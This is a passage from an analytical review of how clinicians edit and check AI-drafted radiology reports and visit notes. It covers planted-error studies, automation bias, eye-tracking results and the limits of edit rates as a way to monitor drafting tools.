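Sridharan and colleagues interpret the removals as "active critical appraisal", and it's hard to reject findings so often without reading them. But the tool required radiologists to decide only on the findings it showed, and they removed findings about fifteen times as often as they added them. Perhaps the AI missed very little, or perhaps the radiologists searched less once they had reviewed its list.

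The first-round reports could help settle this. If the radiologists found more abnormalities outside the AI's list when working alone, the drafts probably narrowed their search. The study did not assess diagnostic accuracy or discrepancies between reports.

### Janus-Pro-CXR: faster, with more pneumonia

*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a trial that randomly assigned 20 junior radiologists at three Chinese hospitals to work with or without drafts. One radiologist from each group reported on each of 296 patients. Drafts cut reporting time by an average of 27.0 seconds, or 18.3%. They also saved time on more complex X-rays, with a 16.4% reduction for those with three or more findings.

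A junior radiologist edited each draft, followed by a senior one, but the paper doesn't report edit counts for either round. The researchers suggest that clearer drafts may reduce the changes senior radiologists have to make, and edit counts could have tested this.

Indirect evidence suggests that the drafts influenced the diagnoses. Radiologists with drafts diagnosed pneumonia in 52.4% of the 296 patients, while those without drafts diagnosed it in 36.1% from the same X-rays, a difference of about 48 patients. The researchers suggest that the drafts gave junior radiologists the confidence to turn a "possible" diagnosis into a definite one. The reports alone don't show how many of the extra diagnoses were right, and an overconfident draft would have the same effect.

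One example in *From Bench to Bedside* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, is a report whose impression matches the draft's word for word and whose findings differ only in phrasing, such as "partially blurred margins" for "partial blurring of margins". Bai and colleagues present this as a success because the draft reported bronchitis and the senior radiologist agreed, while the junior radiologist working alone described the lungs as clear.

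But the draft also mentioned calcification in the aorta and minor inflammatory changes in the lungs. The junior radiologist kept both findings, but neither appears in the report the senior radiologist released. If a hospital had logged only the junior radiologist's edits, the draft would have looked almost perfect.

### First Read: fewer errors, but no view of the edits

The largest study of signed reports comes from the company Aidoc and tests its investigational drafting tool, First Read. *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports the results, which Aidoc released on November 30. Specialist radiologists reviewed more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray reports without knowing which ones their colleagues had written with First Read.

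| | Without First Read | With First Read |
|---|---|---|
| CT: reviewer agreed with the report | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| CT: discrepancy likely to be clinically important | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| Chest X-ray: reviewer agreed with the report | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| Chest X-ray: discrepancy likely to be clinically important | 4.8% | 3.3% |

Aidoc describes the CT result as a 45% reduction in discrepancies, which amounts to one fewer important discrepancy in every 50 reports. The chest X-ray result amounts to one fewer in about 67. These would be worthwhile gains in a busy hospital, but Aidoc calls the study preliminary, and the comparison depends on why the radiologists used First Read for some examinations and not others. If they tended to use it for easier ones, their reports would have had fewer errors even without it.

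The results may be consistent with Northwestern's finding of no change in accuracy. At First Read's chest X-ray rates, 400 reports would contain about 19 important discrepancies if written without drafts and about 13 if written with them. Northwestern's peer review compared 400 reports of each kind, and chance could easily hide a difference that small.

Agreement and discrepancy rates describe the signed report but don't show how the radiologist arrived at it. The error rate could have fallen because First Read drafted findings that the radiologists would otherwise have missed, or because the radiologists corrected many poor drafts and looked more carefully as a result. A hospital would have less reason for concern in the first case, but in the second it would need to protect the radiologists' checking time. Telling the two apart would require comparing the drafts line by line with the signed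 reports.

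## Whether radiologists catch the errors in a draft

Acceptance rose during the KARA-CXR experiment, but that doesn't show whether readers also let more errors through. A few teams have measured how often reviewers catch errors by planting them in draft text. Others have tested simpler kinds of wrong AI advice, such as a box drawn around a healthy part of a lung.

### Why an edit rate cannot measure checking

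Suppose that a share *e* of the lines in a set of drafts is wrong. The radiologist corrects a share *c* of the wrong lines, which is the catch rate, and makes stylistic edits to a share *s* of the correct lines. Then:

Edit rate = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*s*

Share of lines still wrong after editing = *e*(1 − *c*)

Two hospitals with very different drafts and reviewers can have the same edit rate.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
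|---|---|---|
| Draft lines that are wrong (*e*) | 10% | 20% |
| Catch rate (*c*) | 90% | 45% |
| Correct lines edited for style (*s*) | 10% | 11.25% |
| Corrections, as a share of all lines | 9% | 9% |
| Stylistic edits, as a share of all lines | 9% | 9% |
| Edit rate | 18% | 18% |
| Lines still wrong after editing | 1% | 11% |

Hospital B signs eleven times as many wrong lines as Hospital A. Sorting the edits by purpose would not reveal this, because both hospitals make the same number of corrections and of stylistic edits. Detecting the difference also requires *e*, which a hospital can estimate by having someone read the images independently. Alternatively, it can plant errors in the drafts, which could also serve as a routine audit.

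A falling edit rate is just as ambiguous. Hospital A's rate would drop from 18% to 14% if a better model halved the share of wrong lines to 5%, leaving 0.5% of lines wrong after editing. The rate would also drop to 14% if radiologists using the original model caught 50% of errors instead of 90%, but that would leave 5% of lines wrong.

The formula leaves out omissions, because an omitted finding has no line in the draft. It also ignores correct lines that the reviewer makes wrong. If 5% of lines are wrong and the reviewer catches half of them, introducing errors into 3% of the correct lines leaves more wrong lines in the signed report than in the draft. This risk matters more as drafts improve, because there are fewer errors to catch.

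### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Trust is a belief about how good the drafts are, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a draft's content, whether or not that content is correct. A radiologist can distrust a model and still keep most of the lines it drafts because the shift is busy.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. The review *Augmentation or erosion* traces the idea to research on aviation. It also raises the concern that fluent, confident text from generative models could strengthen the bias, though none of the studies it covers tested this directly.

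Leaving a correct line unchanged can't reveal automation bias. An error left in the report is better evidence, but not proof. A radiologist who signs a draft that omits a faint fracture might also have missed the fracture when working alone. Showing that the draft caused the miss requires comparing AI-assisted readings with unaided readings of similar images.

### Planted errors in radiology text

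The planted-error experiment closest to ordinary reporting is *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, a pilot study by Acosta, Dogra and colleagues. One board-certified radiologist and two residents each reported 20 chest CT scans, starting from a normal template for half of them and from a simulated AI draft for the other half. GPT-4 made the drafts by adding findings from the original reports to a template. It also introduced one to three errors, such as false findings and omissions, for half of the scans. An independent radiologist counted the clinically significant errors in the signed reports.

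| | Normal template | AI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Signed reports | 29 | 30 |
| Median reporting time | 573 seconds | 435 seconds |
| Significant errors per report | 0.38 | 0.27 |

The drafts cut the median time by 24%, and the signed reports had slightly fewer errors: the error rates correspond to about 8 errors with the drafts and 11 with the template. The study was too small to show that the readers stayed vigilant. A rough 95% interval, calculated from the published standard deviations, runs from 0.45 fewer errors per report with the drafts to 0.23 more, which would be a 60% increase.

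Acosta and colleagues don't report how many of the planted errors the readers caught, but their totals allow a rough estimate. About 15 of the 30 drafts probably contained planted errors, so there were between 15 and 45 errors altogether. If all of them were clinically significant, at most 8 survived, so the readers caught at least 47% if there were 15 errors, or at least 82% if there were 45. The true rate may be lower, because planted errors that the independent radiologist considered minor could have survived without being counted.

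The template also contained wrong lines. It described everything as normal, so when a patient had fluid around the lungs, the reader had to overwrite the line ruling it out. The AI drafts already included most of the real findings, so they left fewer lines to overwrite. The readers could therefore have been less careful with the drafts and still have signed reports with no more errors than when they used the template.

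The software highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, whether or not it was correct. This would have drawn attention to a false finding, but an omission would have looked like the normal text around it. The paper does not compare catch rates for the two kinds of error. Its subgroups were small, and it reports only that drafts with and without planted errors showed no significant difference from the template. Four of the seven authors were part-time employees of a2z Radiology AI.

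Radiologists miss some planted errors even when their only task is to find them. For *RadMatch* (2026), a test set for software that evaluates radiology reports, four board-certified radiologists marked errors in reports without knowing how many each report contained. Two of the four read each report.

| Errors planted in the report | Average errors marked per reading |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 |
| 1–2 | 1.3 |
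| 3–4 | 2.7 |
| 5–7 | 4.2 |

In the last group, the radiologists marked an average of 4.2 errors per report. Each report contained at least five planted errors, so they missed at least 16% of them. Someone who also has to interpret the images and write the report might well miss more.

The *RadMatch* team intended every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists judged 71% of the false findings insignificant. A reviewer may knowingly leave a harmless false finding in a report, so a catch rate is more informative if radiologists first rate the severity of the planted errors.

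### Editing a draft without fixing the error

Doctors outside radiology missed most of the planted errors in a simulation that Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes how 20 primary care doctors reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors:

- a misspelled drug name
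- outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that doctors missed two-thirds of the errors on average. Each of the four errors was missed by at least 65% of the doctors, and only one doctor corrected all four.

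Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty replies unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least four of the 20 doctors (20%) must have edited the reply but left the error in. An edit log would show that these doctors had changed the text, and a manager might wrongly conclude that they had checked it.

After the task, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. Their trust had some basis, because 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error. The researchers suggest that this reliability made the doctors less vigilant. The experiment measured how often the doctors caught errors, but it can't show how much automation bias contributed to the errors they missed. All 20 doctors worked from drafts, so we don't know how many would have recognised ketoacidosis from the parent's message alone.

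The catch rate can also vary greatly by type of error. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in a children's emergency department where doctors reviewed AI drafts of real discharge documents containing errors the model itself had made.

| Error in the draft | Number | Corrected by the doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Claim with no support in the patient's record | 22 | 18 (82%) |
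| Abbreviation expanded into the wrong words | 22 | 6 (27%) |
| Both kinds | 44 | 24 (55%) |

The overall rate of 55% describes neither kind of error well. A doctor who has just seen the child may notice an invented claim at once, but a wrongly expanded abbreviation can sound plausible. The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts (83%), so the surviving errors did not come only from drafts signed without changes. No discrepancy in the final records was rated as seriously consequential.

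### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Even very experienced radiologists often follow wrong AI advice about mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious it looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust in the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

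| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was correct | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is a kind of catch rate, but it may not carry over to draft reports. Neighbouring BI-RADS categories can be hard to tell apart, so a suggestion may sway a radiologist who is unsure, while a line in a draft describing a pacemaker that isn't there should be easier to reject. The suggestions were also simulated, and a hospital would be unlikely to keep using a tool that was wrong 30% of the time.

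Wrong advice from people can have a similar effect. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made participants significantly less accurate under either label. A resident's draft may therefore also mislead a senior radiologist, and a low catch rate for AI drafts doesn't show that drafts by people would be safer.

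### One reader who followed the AI almost every time

An average can hide large differences between radiologists. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2025), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, tested three radiologists on 180 chest X-rays, 120 of which showed a single lung nodule or mass. CAD, or computer-aided detection, is software that marks suspicious areas on an image. In the first session, the radiologists saw boxes they believed came from an AI. At least two weeks later, they read the same X-rays without boxes.

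The researchers had arranged the boxes to be right on 144 images and wrong on 36. Of those 36, 12 showed a nodule with no box, 12 showed a nodule with no box and a healthy area with one, and 12 were normal X-rays with a box. The readers knew the AI was supposed to have 80% sensitivity and specificity, meaning it would find 80% of the nodules and leave 80% of the normal images unmarked.

The paper gives percentages for each group of images, from which the numbers of correct readings follow.

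| Correct readings | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (144 images), with boxes | 115 | 142 | 124 |
| AI right, without boxes | 112 | 110 | 107 |
| AI wrong (36 images), with boxes | 28 | 4 | 23 |
| AI wrong, without boxes | 26 | 23 | 23 |
| All 180 images, with boxes | 143 | 146 | 147 |
| All 180 images, without boxes | 138 | 133 | 130 |

On the 36 misleading images, Readers 1 and 3 did at least as well with the AI's boxes as without them, but Reader 2 went from 23 correct readings to 4. Reader 2 followed the AI in 94.6% of cases, compared with 71.4% and 77.4% for the other two, according to Matsumoto and colleagues. These rates exclude the 12 images on which the AI both missed a nodule and boxed a healthy area.

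Reader 2 caught the error in only 11% of the 36 misleading images, compared with 78% and 64% for the other two readers. But Reader 2's overall score of 146 was about the same as theirs and almost identical to the AI's score of 144. A department that tracked only overall accuracy would miss this difference and have no reason to worry about Reader 2.

On X-rays where the AI had correctly boxed a nodule, the eye tracker showed that reader 2 typically spent 5.2 seconds per image and looked over 53% of the lung area. Readers 1 and 3 spent 14.6 and 13.2 seconds and covered 86% and 74%. Reader 2 was also by far the fastest without boxes, at 4.4 seconds, so the boxes did not cause the quick reading, but they may have more influence on someone who already reads quickly.

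On average, readers with the boxes reached the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner but spent 4.9 seconds longer on each image and looked at more of the lungs. Matsumoto and colleagues describe this pattern as "find fast, verify thoroughly". The order of the sessions could instead explain it, because the session with boxes came first, when the images and equipment were new to the readers.

Something other than the boxes seems to have changed between sessions. On the 48 normal X-rays that never had a box, reader 1 wrongly reported a nodule 13 times in the first session and 3 times in the second. The main gaze analysis excluded images on which the AI was wrong, so it can't show whether reader 2 looked at the missed nodules.

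### What eye movements can and cannot show

A mammography study published in July 2026 tracked readers' eyes when the AI was wrong. Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues had ten readers interpret mammograms alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives the results for the 14 cancers that the AI missed.

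| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of these cancers that readers detected | 71% | 39% |
| Fixations per second | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Duration of a fixation | 0.56 seconds | 0.54 seconds |

The readers detected far fewer of the cancers with AI, but their eye movements hardly changed. They made about 6% fewer fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) per second, and each was about 4% shorter. Perhaps they looked at the cancers and dismissed them because the AI had not marked them, or did not look at the few places that mattered. These averages can't distinguish the two. A hospital that recorded eye movements could confirm that a radiologist had looked at the image, but a normal record would not prove that the radiologist had checked the AI's conclusion.

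False marks had the opposite effect. On the 14 normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it, meaning they raised fewer false alarms. The tool gave each mark a score out of 100, and low scores may have reassured the readers. For example, one normal mammogram had three marks with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on it when working alone, but only two did with the AI.

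*Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025), an eye-tracking study from University Hospital Aachen, comes closer to draft reports because the AI filled in the report itself. Six residents and two medical students read the images in the 35-image experiment that compared free text, an empty template and an AI-completed template. The researchers measured how well the reports agreed with the majority view of six expert radiologists, using Cohen's kappa, on which 1 means perfect agreement.

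| | Free text | Empty template | AI-completed template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices: agreement with experts | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| More experienced readers: agreement with experts | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Novices: time looking at the X-ray | 28.4 seconds | 16.5 seconds | 8.8 seconds |
| More experienced readers: time looking at the X-ray | 8.1 seconds | 6.1 seconds | 6.5 seconds |

The novices looked at the X-ray for about half as long when the AI had filled in the template as when the template was empty, though the difference was not statistically significant with so few readers. Their agreement with the experts still rose, because the AI was better at the task than they were. Looking less would probably be riskier with a weaker model.

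The AI's agreement with the experts was 0.81. The readers would have matched that by accepting every suggestion, but they averaged 0.71, so their edits made the reports worse overall. A count of edits alone would have made the readers who changed the most look the most careful.

Khoobi and colleagues suggest that distrust may explain the harmful edits. The instructions told readers that the AI was a work in progress and might make mistakes, and six of the eight reported low trust in it. Some of the edits may have mattered little to patients, because the template also graded severity, so changing a finding from mild to moderate could lower the score.

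Readers using either template also paid less attention to areas it did not cover, including the tops of the lungs and structures outside the lungs and heart. If a full-text draft has the same effect, radiologists may be less likely to notice findings it omits. But the templates in the experiment had no space for findings in the areas they left out, so readers had little reason to look there.

### When a draft helps more than it misleads

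AI advice can also help radiologists find abnormalities they would otherwise miss. In the experiment by Matsumoto and colleagues, the three readers found 60 correctly boxed nodules that they missed when reading without boxes, and missed 10 that they found without boxes. In the AIRead experiment, full-text drafts helped radiologists detect more abnormalities in the lining of the lungs.

Reports can improve even if radiologists catch few of the errors in drafts. Suppose that radiologists working alone make important errors in 4% of reports, while a model makes them in 2%. A radiologist who signed every draft without checking it would catch none of the model's errors but would still halve the error rate. This could explain the lower discrepancy rates that Imaging Technology News reported for First Read.

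EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* describes a study at the Technical University of Munich in which five radiologists read chest X-rays from 1,200 patients without AI and with each of four commercial tools. None of the tools consistently improved accuracy, and some led to more false positives. The radiologists had between one and six years of experience, so the result can't be explained by experts having no room to improve.

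The benefit of advice depends partly on how often it is wrong. In the experiment by Matsumoto and colleagues, reader 2 gained 32 correct readings on the 144 images where the AI was right and lost 19 on the 36 where it was wrong. At those rates, the AI's boxes would help this reader as long as the AI was wrong on fewer than about 30% of images. Readers 1 and 3 lost nothing overall on the misleading images, so they could benefit even if the AI were wrong more often.

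A reader can find more abnormalities overall with AI and still miss some they would have caught alone. Reader 2 found 97 nodules with the AI's boxes and 95 without them. With the boxes, this reader found 16 more of the nodules that the AI had boxed and 14 fewer of those it had missed. If several radiologists rely on the same model in this way, they will tend to miss the same abnormalities, and a second opinion from a colleague using the same drafts will offer less protection.

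## What clinicians edit in AI-drafted visit notes

The experiments on planted errors and wrong AI advice involved at most a few dozen readers each. Much larger records exist for outpatient visit notes, because many clinics now use ambient documentation software, which listens to a consultation and drafts a note for the clinician to edit and sign.

O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) describe in *For the record* how AI drafts visit notes. A microphone picks up the conversation, speech recognition turns it into a transcript with each speaker labelled, and a language model drafts a note from the transcript. The clinician reviews the draft and approves it for the patient's record. Some products delete the recording automatically, so the clinician may soon have only memory to check the note against.

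At the University of California, Irvine, where much of this research took place, the software can draft four sections of a visit note: the history of present illness (the patient's account of the problem), the physical examination, the results, and the assessment and plan (what the clinician thinks is wrong and intends to do). Clinicians choose which sections to use.

### A pilot with edit data on 960 notes

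O'Kane and colleagues reviewed 57 studies and found that few measured how much editing the drafts needed. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a pilot from the University of California, Davis, did measure it. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians who had volunteered to try an ambient tool produced 7,545 notes with it. They changed a median of 9.0% of the words in a note, and the middle half of notes ranged from 2.5% to 21.9%. They left 14.9% of notes unedited.

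Only 960 notes, 12.7% of the total, had this measure. Family practice and internal medicine account for 935 of them, so the 9.0% mainly reflects primary care. The 21 notes from ear, nose and throat surgeons had a median of 34.4%.

The vendor divided the number of words added, substituted or deleted by the number of words in the final note. By this measure, a physician who kept all of a 150-word draft and added 50 words would have changed 25% of the note. The retention measure in *KnowBench* would count the same draft as 100% retained.

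The physicians also rated 356 drafts for errors. They found omissions in 18%, invented content in 11.5%, and real but misattributed or inaccurate content in 9.3%. In 5.3% of drafts, an error could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. They reported no concerns about 68% of drafts. If the 960 notes were similar, physicians edited about 85% of drafts but would have reported a fault in only 32%, so they edited more than half of all drafts for some other reason. The pilot did not link the ratings to the edits, so it can't show whether the unedited drafts were the ones without faults.

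### Dropped, replaced and inserted sentences

Zhou and colleagues compared drafts with final text in 62,811 note sections from two vendors' tools.

| Edit | Sentences | Share of edits | Average per section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 216,199 | 50% | 3.4 |
| Replaced | 52,542 | 12% | 0.8 |
| Inserted | 165,939 | 38% | 2.6 |

They don't give the number of unchanged sentences, so these counts can't be turned into an edit rate. They started with 98,311 sections and excluded those with no final text or no recorded specialty. Some excluded sections may be drafts that a clinician discarded entirely. Abandoned drafts are common elsewhere. In a network of emergency departments described in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, only 13,400 of 17,780 recording sessions led to a signed AI-drafted note.

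Zhou and colleagues focused mainly on hedging, the use of words such as "likely" or "may" to express uncertainty. When clinicians replaced text, they removed 6,990 hedging terms and added 10,381, 49% more than they removed. Of the 6,568 sections where these replacements involved terms that signal certainty or doubt, 52% became less certain and 38% became more certain.

Much of that increase comes from longer text. The replaced passages grew by 43%, from an average of 3.8 words per section to 5.45, so the number of hedging terms per hundred words rose only from about 2.9 to 3.0. The sentences clinicians inserted had almost the same density, about 3.1. The list of hedging terms also includes "or" and "if". The most frequent swap was "likely" to "possibly" (71 cases), followed by "or" to "if" (45). Zhou and colleagues don't count the hedging terms in dropped sentences, so it remains unknown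 whether the final notes were more cautious overall.

Clinicians sometimes deliberately add uncertainty to a draft. Guo and colleagues heard in interviews that drafts stated possibilities as facts. One clinician said that unless they stated aloud that tests were meant to confirm a diagnosis, the draft recorded the diagnosis as confirmed.

### Five kinds of edit

In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) read 200 edited notes by 73 clinicians in 33 specialties and grouped the edits into five themes.

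| Theme | Example |
|---|---|
| Revising facts and details | A past hospital stay becomes an emergency department visit |
| Adding detail the specialty needs | A hand surgery note gains test scores for individual fingers |
| Adjusting certainty | "Due to" becomes "likely due to" |
| Replacing conversational language | "She's doing okay" becomes "patient reports stable condition" |
| Reorganising and condensing | A long paragraph becomes a bulleted list |

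The researchers also coded each of 713 edits by content, allowing more than one code per edit. Tests, procedures and other orders appeared in 40.0% of edits, symptoms in 30.3%, medications in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. Changes in terminology appeared in 11.6% and changes in tone or certainty in 7.2%.

These figures may make the editing look more like error correction than it was. The scheme had no code for trimming, so cutting a rambling but accurate description of a cough counted as a "symptom" edit. The researchers also did not check whether the draft or the edit was correct. Style and substance were sometimes hard to separate, too. The researchers describe a change from "a disintegrating disc" to "a bulging disc" as a matter of terminology, but it could alter what a later reader believes about the patient's spine.

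In interviews, clinicians gave reasons for their edits that the text alone doesn't show. Some edits corrected serious mistakes, as when a draft gave a patient the transplant history of their spouse, who was also in the room. Others were meant for people outside the consultation. A neurosurgeon made sure the history recorded how many weeks of physical therapy the patient had tried, because insurers require this before they approve an operation. Several clinicians found the drafts too long, and one called them "too wordy and paragraphy".

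### Why visit notes seem to need more deletions

In Zhou and colleagues' data, deletions outnumber rewrites four to one, and insertions outnumber rewrites three to one. The radiology exercises look quite different from this pattern, but so does a second count from the Irvine health system, in which Guo and colleagues compared their 200 notes word by word.

| Record | Deletions | Rewrites | Deletions per 100 rewrites |
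|---|---|---|---|
| MAIRA-2 review, lines | 2 | 11 | 18 |
| ReFiSco version 0, lines (reconstructed) | 122 | 232 | 53 |
| ReFiSco version 1, lines (reconstructed) | 268 | 250 | 107 |
| Visit notes, whole sentences | 216,199 | 52,542 | 411 |
| Visit notes, word by word | 393 | 855 | 46 |

The word-by-word figure falls within the radiology range, so at least part of the difference comes from how researchers align the two texts. Cutting a ten-sentence passage counts as ten deletions when researchers compare sentences, but can count as one when they compare words. Zhou and colleagues' sentence matching also records a heavily rewritten sentence as a deletion and an insertion, while the ReFiSco annotators' line-by-line corrections did not split rewrites this way.

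If every inserted sentence was really a new version of a dropped one, there would be 218,481 rewrites, 50,260 deletions and no insertions, and rewrites would outnumber deletions by four to one. If about half of the inserted sentences were rewrites, deletions and rewrites would be equal. Nobody has published the true share, so the original four-to-one ratio of deletions to rewrites is not good evidence that clinicians prefer deleting to rewriting.

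However the sentences are paired, clinicians dropped 50,260 more sentences than they inserted. Merging sentences could explain some of this, but the drafts also seem to have been too long. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) counted everyday and clinical terms in 35,439 notes from Irvine. Everyday terms fell by 28.1% between draft and final note and clinical terms by 29.1%, as they would if clinicians were mostly shortening the text. The researchers had expected clinicians to translate everyday language into medical language, but only 1.2% of the deletions of everyday terms came with the matching clinical term in its place. A plain X-ray report is only around 50 words long, so there is much less to cut.

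Doctors do seem to delete less from shorter drafts. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues (2026) studied 248 drafts from a Melbourne emergency department. The median draft was only 168 words long. Doctors added 18,140 words and deleted 2,274. The published length of the final notes is about 6,300 words shorter than these totals imply, but even if all the missing words were uncounted deletions, doctors would still have added twice as many words as they removed. Draft length may not be the only cause, because the department used a different product from Irvine's and its doctors could dictate to the software as well as let it listen.

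Length can't explain why clinicians insert so much. They may be adding information from the consultation that the software didn't have, such as what they saw during the examination or thought without saying. That would fit the estimate by Jeong and colleagues that more than 45% of edited notes contain a change the software's input did not support. To produce the estimate, a language model flagged 57% of notes, and a researcher checked 20 of those notes and confirmed 80%. With so small a sample, the true figure could reasonably be anywhere from about 33% to 52%, even before allowing for notes the language model failed to flag.

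Yet most insertions in Melbourne added things said in the consultation that the draft had left out. Of the 872 passages doctors added, 722 (83%) contained information already in the transcript. The two findings are compatible because doctors made an average of 3.5 additions per note. If each addition had a 17% chance of containing information missing from the transcript, and the additions were spread evenly, nearly half of the notes would have at least one such addition. Doctors' presence at the consultation helps explain why so many notes contain new information, but the model's omissions probably account for more of the added text.

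Being at the visit also changes how a clinician finds an error. Jinoos Yazdany, a rheumatologist who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco, gave an example in workshop slides published with Lee's *AI in Clinical Practice* (2026). A patient had serious side effects from the drug tacrolimus, and they decided to stop it, but the draft note read "Continue tacrolimus". A doctor who remembers the decision can spot this without looking anything up. A radiologist has no such memory and must check the draft against the image. But the image remains available, so a colleague can later check whether an unchanged line was right. A colleague can't do this for a line about what the patient said if the clinic has deleted the recording of the visit.

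### The spread between clinicians

Clinicians who use the same tool vary widely in how much they edit. Cho and colleagues sorted 207 clinicians into three groups based on how much the number of everyday terms fell from draft to final text and how often that number stayed the same.

| Group | Clinicians | Average change in clinical terms | Sections with no change in terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate editors | 175 (84.5%) | −19.2 | 5.5% |
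| Heavy editors | 28 (13.5%) | −142.1 | 1.7% |
| Minimal editors | 4 (1.9%) | 0 | 100% |

The researchers set the software to find three groups, so the table doesn't prove that three natural types exist. It does show that an average can be misleading. When each clinician is weighted equally, the average change is a loss of about 35 clinical terms, which is nearly twice the loss for a moderate editor and a quarter of the loss for a heavy one. The 28 heavy editors account for 54% of the total.

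The mix of groups did not differ significantly between specialties, although the difference was close to the usual threshold for significance. Clinicians also disagree about the quality of the drafts. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, some users of one tool found its notes accurate and detailed, while others found them full of errors.

A low edit rate can come from several habits. Some clinicians may learn to say their reasoning aloud so that the draft includes it. Others use only the sections that suit them. Yazdany never uses the drafted assessment and plan, because writing her own is part of how she thinks through a case. Her edit rate could look very low or very high, depending on how the software logs an unused section. Some clinicians may sign drafts without reading them. The four minimal editors each had more than ten sections,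 and if their drafts were as faulty as those at Davis, some errors probably needed correcting. These clinicians may have fixed nothing, or they may have fixed names or doses, which would not change the number of terms.

The average for a whole clinic also depends on who uses the tool most. At Davis, physicians changed between 1.9% and 69.3% of words on average, and each wrote between 10 and 809 notes. If the lightest editor wrote 809 notes and the heaviest wrote 10, their combined average would be 2.7% per note. If they swapped workloads but kept the same software and editing habits, it would be 68.5%. A clinic's edit rate could therefore fall because its heaviest editors stopped using the tool.

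This spread is a reason to be cautious about the radiology exercises, several of which relied on one reader. The radiologist in the SAE-Rad study changed 80% of lines, and the one in the MAIRA-2 review changed about 10%. The models and instructions differed, and written instructions should make annotators edit more alike than doctors in a clinic do. But physicians at Davis differed by almost as much while using the same product, so some of the gap between the two exercises may come from differences between the two radiologists.

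## Using edit records to oversee drafting tools

A hospital that keeps every draft alongside its signed report can use the differences to monitor the drafting tool and to train a better one. It also needs second readings or planted errors to find the errors radiologists left in.

### Watching for changes in the edits

Clinicians edit so differently from one another that a hospital learns more by following the same radiologists over time, on the same type of examination, than by comparing radiologists. The hospital also needs to separate serious edits from minor ones. *RADAR*, the CT test set built from senior radiologists' revisions of trainees' reports, contains 255 real edits to reports on 50 emergency examinations. A radiologist rated 184 of these edits (72%) as negligible, 52 as moderate and 19 (7%) as critical.

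An overall edit count can therefore hide a dangerous change. Suppose a hospital logs 1,000 edits a month, of which 10 delete false findings that could have led to treatment. If a software update doubles those deletions, the total rises to only 1,010, well within normal monthly variation. If the hospital counted those deletions separately, the rise to 20 would be hard to miss, because chance alone would produce 20 or more in only about one month in 300. A rise to 13 would be harder to spot, because chance alone would produce 13 or more in about one month in five. Real counts vary more than this, since one radiologist's shift can produce a cluster of similar edits.

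Even a clear change has more than one possible cause.

| Change in the record | Possible change in the drafts | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| More deletions | New false findings | Longer or more repetitive drafts; a heavy editor has joined |
| More insertions | More omissions | Sicker patients; radiologists are searching the images more carefully |
| More rewrites | More wrong locations or other details | A new drafting style that radiologists dislike |
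| Fewer edits of every kind | Fewer errors | Less checking; heavy editors have stopped using the tool |

A hospital can check whether the drafts have changed by regularly running the tool on a fixed set of past examinations that already have careful independent readings. If edits fall by a third but the tool makes as many errors on the fixed set as before, better drafts probably don't explain the drop. The hospital needs to add newer examinations occasionally, because old images won't show how well the tool works with a new scanner or a different mix of patients.

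FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026, includes such tests among the options for monitoring AI after it goes on sale. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA paper also raises the problem of a device built on another company's model, which that company may update. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, has proposed rerunning tests every night to catch unannounced updates. A hospital should at least record the model version with each draft, so it can check whether a jump in deletions began with an update.

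### Using viewing time to choose what to check

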